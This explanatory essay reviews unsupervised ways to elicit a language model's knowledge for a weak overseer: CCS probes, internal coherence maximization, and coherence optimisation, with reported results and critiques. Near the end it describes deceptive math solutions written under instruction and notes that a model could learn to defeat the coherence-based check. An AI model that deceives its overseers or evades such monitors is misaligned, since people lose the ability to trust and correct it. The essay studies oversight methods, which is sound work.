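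Even in their own tests, the methods had some help that she wouldn't have. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of a fully unsupervised probe meant "true", and chose the layer of activations on which CCS did best on the original mathematics problems. Success on a standard benchmark is also weak evidence for her, because benchmarks often have balanced answers, clear questions and no feature more salient than truth.

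The probe's loss doesn't reveal the problem either, since the banana probe's loss was zero. Disagreement between probes can sometimes reveal it. When almost half of Chinchilla's probes gave Alice's answers about companies and the rest gave the right ones, a developer without labels could have seen that the probes had learned at least two different features. But when Alice stated her opinion outright, it was so salient that the probes no longer split this way.

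An overseer can still test for distractions she thinks of by planting them, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Suppose she has 1,000 claims and adds "a professor thinks this is true" to a random half and "a professor thinks this is false" to the rest. The method should classify about the same share of each half as true if the professor's opinion doesn't affect it, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points. A larger gap would show that the opinion affects the method's answers. She can run this test without knowing whether any of the claims is true, but it can't reveal a distraction already in her data that she didn't think to vary.

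## Labelling many questions by their mutual coherence

Contrast-consistent search compares only the two halves of each pair, so a probe that detects bananas can have zero loss. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a requirement that the labels on different questions fit together. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. Developers can then train the model on these labels without anyone supplying an answer.

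Earlier methods used parts of this idea. Liu, Chao and colleagues, in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, had models label data over several rounds. *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* describes answering many questions jointly instead of one at a time.

### The objective

Suppose *D* is a set of questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … with labels *y*₁, *y*₂, … To measure how well the labels fit together, ICM puts all but one of the labelled questions into a prompt as examples. It then asks the model about the remaining question and records the probability the model gives to that question's current label. It does this for every question and adds up the logarithms:

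*P*(*D*) = Σ log Pr(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other questions and their labels).

Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. It is zero if the model can predict every label with certainty, and negative otherwise. A second quantity, *I*(*D*), counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule. For mathematics, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The search looks for labels with a high value of

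*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started with an α of 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

### A search on four sums

Nobody could score every possible labelling, since 1,000 yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM instead uses a form of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result early on but becomes stricter over time:

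1. Pick a few questions, usually eight, label them at random, and repair any clashes.
2. Pick another question, preferably one related to those already labelled. The search may also return to a question that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
4. If this causes a clash, try every permitted combination of labels for the two questions and keep the one with the highest score.
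5. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, accept the change with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where the temperature *T* starts at 10 and gradually declines.
6. Repeat from step 2.

With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the start, but only 2% of the time after 1,000 steps.

For example, take four claims, with an α of 20 and made-up probabilities:

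- *a*: 7 + 5 = 12
- *b*: 7 + 5 = 13
- *c*: 8 + 6 = 14
- *d*: 8 + 6 = 15

The search begins by labelling *b* and *c* true at random. One of these sums is right and the other wrong, so the labels do little to support each other, and the model gives each a 45% probability given the other. The score is 20 × 2 × ln 0.45, or −31.9. The search then picks *a*, which the model labels true. This clashes with *b*, so the search tries the permitted combinations and finds that labelling *a* true and *b* false fits best with *c*. Each of the three labels now has a probability of 85%, and the score rises to −9.8. Finally, the search picks *d* and labels it false. All four labels are now correct, each with a probability of 90%, and the score rises to −8.4.

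But other labellings can have higher scores. If three claims are all labelled true, a model may give "true" a 98% probability for the fourth just by continuing the pattern:

| Labels for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Probability of each label | α · *P* | *I* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 90% | −8.4 | 0 | −8.4 |
| All true | 98% | −1.6 | 4 | −5.6 |
| All false | 98% | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

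Predictability alone would favour giving every claim the same label. Labelling them all true creates two clashes, and the formula counts each one twice, but the penalty here is too small to change the result. Wen and colleagues found that many clashes remained when they used only the score, so they added the repairs in step 4.

The rule for mathematics allows every claim to be labelled false, since two answers can both be wrong. The search may avoid this outcome because it starts with mixed labels and changes only one or two at a time. In comparisons, exactly one of each pair of opposite statements must be true, so the labels can't be all true or all false.

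The search also has to avoid swapping true and false. Contrast-consistent search needs outside information to tell which group of statements is true, but ICM's prompts contain the words "true" and "false", whose meanings the model has already learned. This helps keep the labels the right way round, because the model will assign a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" both being true than to both being false.

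### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models. The models had to recognise correct solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and correct answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. On a third dataset, Alpaca, they had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. On a fourth, they had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table compares the accuracy of models that used ICM's labels with that of models that used labels from other sources, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS):

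| Task | Correct labels | One person's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | | 77.0% | | 79.7% |

Without examples or training, the models were right about 60% of the time on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. On the three tasks that had correct labels, accuracy with ICM was within about a percentage point of accuracy with those labels. On Alpaca, the answer key was the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from a single crowd worker. ICM therefore did better than individual workers' labels at predicting a group's majority vote.

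The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that labels London false must then label Rome and Moscow false too, even if it has no information about them. Wen and colleagues had found their results suspiciously good and repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, but information about the correct labels would still leak if the file grouped the answers in this way.

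ICM's errors also differ from random ones. Wen and colleagues made an equally accurate set of labels with randomly placed errors, and models learned less from it. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own concept of correctness. If so, ICM's errors also follow that concept, and an overseer would find them harder to notice than random errors.

The test on authors' gender comes closest to the situation of a weak overseer. Five annotators labelled pairs of posts, and their labels never broke the consistency rule. But Wen and colleagues estimated the annotators' accuracy at only 60%, and it was 53.8% on the examples meant for training. ICM reached about 80%, so people who could not do the task well still got good labels from the model. But the model may not have needed much help. Shrivastava and colleagues found that it was already about 75% accurate without examples and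 about 78% accurate with many correct ones. Wen and colleagues had measured roughly 65% without examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues think different prompt formats may explain part of the discrepancy.

### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long for many to fit into one prompt, so they changed the method. They divided 5,000 comparisons into groups, trained a model on the labels of all but one group, used it to relabel the group left out, and repeated this for every group.

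Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average when scored by a third reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Since another Claude model did the scoring, the test doesn't show which assistant people would prefer.

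In a direct test of the two reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had been slightly better than the same number of human labels, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues had reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that an assistant based on that model beat its human-supervised counterpart. ICM's accuracy rose from 69% to 79% with the stronger model, but accuracy with human labels rose even more. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task.

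### Poems about the sun

ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Labels that favoured every sun poem would have been perfectly consistent, and a model that saw enough of them might have predicted them easily. But nothing led the search to this preference over a more ordinary idea of a good poem. An overseer with an unusual preference would have to state it or give examples.

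### What the consistency rule adds

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always gave every statement the same label. They concluded that the rule mainly prevents this failure and that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by trying much simpler methods on the same datasets. For each method, they measured how much it closed the accuracy gap between an unaided model and one with correct labels. For example, if accuracy is 60% without help and 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% closes three quarters of the gap.

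| Source of labels | Gap closed with examples in the prompt | Gap closed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with a consistency rule | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row shows that examples with random labels were enough to close more than half the gap. These examples contain no information about which answers are right, but they show the model the task and the answer format. On Alpaca, one example with a random label worked almost as well as several with correct labels. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones.

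Some of the original gap also came from an extra space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts. If "The capital of France is" ends with a space, Llama tends to continue with a number, because its training text rarely contains a separate space before a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones.

Bootstrapping reuses the model's own answers as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a version in which the model first answered some questions without help. They then used eight of these answers as examples for a new batch of questions, and answers from that batch as examples for the final test. Accuracy can improve from one round to the next because better examples produce better answers. Using only the most confident answers as examples added little.

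The consistency rule helps by comparing the model's confidence in competing answers. Suppose the model gives "A is better" a 60% probability of being true and "B is better" 55%. If it labels them separately, it calls both true and must be wrong about one. The rule keeps the first and rejects the second, which corrects the model's tendency to say "true" too often. Training on unaided answers corrected in this way almost matched training on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, even with the leak.

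None of these methods optimises mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. The rule therefore seems to matter more, and ICM's elaborate search less, than Wen and colleagues thought. The rule can help only when the overseer has several competing answers to the same question. She can generate these for training, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't let the methods compare answers in the final test, because a user may have only one answer.

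### Where the training collapsed

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM itself, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy but fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On authors' gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers had told the team about similar problems. An overseer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search, so the peak would be of little use to her.

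The search was also slow because each new label requires the model to reconsider all the labels so far. This takes at least 33,000 predictions for 256 questions and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 questions with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The simpler methods had a different weakness. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples instead of the original 2,000 or so, training on correct labels became roughly ten percentage points more accurate. Most of the methods without correct labels didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. This collapse occurred when the model kept producing new labels during training, so that errors it had just learned could affect the next labels. Setting all the labels before training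 prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't improve accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large training run teaches a model something new, which training on its own labels can't do.

All these tests also lacked the difficulties of the 2026 stress tests, in which bootstrapping was among the methods that failed.

### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM can improve a model without new labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers *a*₁, *a*₂, … as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

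χ = log₂ Pr(*a*₁) + log₂ Pr(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ Pr(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

Coherence is computed by predicting each answer only from the ones before it, whereas ICM predicts each answer from all the others. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to the theory that the Moon landings were faked, and two related questions both have the answer "yes" if the theory is right and "no" if it is wrong. Either answer lets the model predict the other with certainty, so two yeses and two noes both get ICM's highest possible predictability score, zero. Their coherence differs. It is −0.01 for the two noes and −6.6 for the two yeses, because the first "yes" has no earlier answer to support it.

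The most coherent set of answers can also exclude the answer that looks best for a single question. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It gives 17.5% to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on chips. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. Similarly, a model that favours a wrong answer to one question might correct it if the right answer fits better with its other answers.

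In machine learning, a regulariser is a penalty that discourages a system from fitting its training examples with needlessly complicated rules. Negative coherence can serve as one because it equals, apart from rounding, the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model's predictions. Suppose a developer has *N* randomly chosen questions with correct labels. She looks for the answers to all the questions that best combine accuracy on these *N* with high coherence. If the correct answers have coherence χ*, Qiu and colleagues show that with probability 1 − δ her accuracy is at least

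1 − √((−4χ* + 2 log₂ *e* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*).

For example, if the model would give each right answer to 1,000 questions a 99% probability after seeing the previous right answers, the correct set of answers takes about 14.5 bits to describe. At 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 63% with 500 labels and 17% with 100 labels. The latter is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions.

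ICM has no correct labels for its task, so this bound can't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that the labels come from pretraining, because a model trained on a great deal of accurate text will tend to assign higher probability to correct answers. They offer only a conjecture, with a heuristic argument, about when maximising coherence alone gives the same result as using labels explicitly.

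The theory gives two main conditions for success:

- **The model must favour the truth as a whole.** It can be wrong about individual questions, but it must find the complete set of correct answers more probable than a typical set of its own answers. Otherwise the search may settle on a coherent falsehood. If the model in the earlier example gave the Moon-hoax theory a 60% probability, the most coherent answers would be the two yeses.
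- **The unlabelled questions must not greatly outnumber the relevant examples in pretraining.** This is easy to satisfy for school mathematics but harder for a specialised subject, and perhaps impossible for questions that nobody has answered.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that, in a certain worst case, the guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities match the source of the correct answers as closely as possible. They therefore recommend pretrained models. But they acknowledge that the theorem concerns only a lower bound on accuracy, and they haven't compared coherence with other regularisers in experiments.

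They describe debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation with two questions: why a claim is right and why it is wrong. A model repeatedly rewrites each argument in response to the other. However, this procedure has no judge and no reward for winning, so the result doesn't apply to the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

In their experiments, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 mathematics questions, using its earlier answers to other questions as examples. Its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Individual runs peaked at 46% on average, usually about halfway through, so many ended well below their best.

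In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions. The answers became more alike, mostly because the scientific ones took on the style of the emotional ones. Eventually the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this example because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

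### Does this strengthen a weak overseer?

An overseer who uses ICM supplies the questions, a description of the task and a consistency rule. She doesn't judge any answers, so her mistaken beliefs about them can't affect the labels. When the model knows much more than she does and understands her description as she intended, she can get labels she couldn't have produced herself, as the test on authors' gender shows.

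However, almost all the knowledge in those labels comes from the model. The annotators' labels were 60% accurate and also satisfied the rule, so satisfying it did not show that ICM's labels were better. Wen and colleagues knew they were better because the bloggers had reported their gender. ICM is therefore better described as a way to draw out a model's knowledge than as a way for an overseer to verify it.

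Choosing labels for their mutual coherence may also fail to draw out the right knowledge, because the labels of a human simulator, which answers as a person would, could fit together just as well. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to reveal superhuman knowledge where people share a consistent and salient false belief.

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to strengthening the overseer's own judgement. They used a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) to assess GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some written honestly and others written under instructions to be wrong but convincing. When the small model assessed solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable each solution became when the model also saw solutions to about four related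 problems. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure.

The weak judge therefore got useful information from relations between answers it couldn't assess individually. But GPT-5 hadn't been trained to defeat this test, and a model that learned to write deceptive solutions in a matching style might pass it. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the measure would detect deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training.

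Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. An overseer could also spot-check ICM's labels on questions she can answer herself. For the other questions, she would have to assume that the model was still using the same concept.
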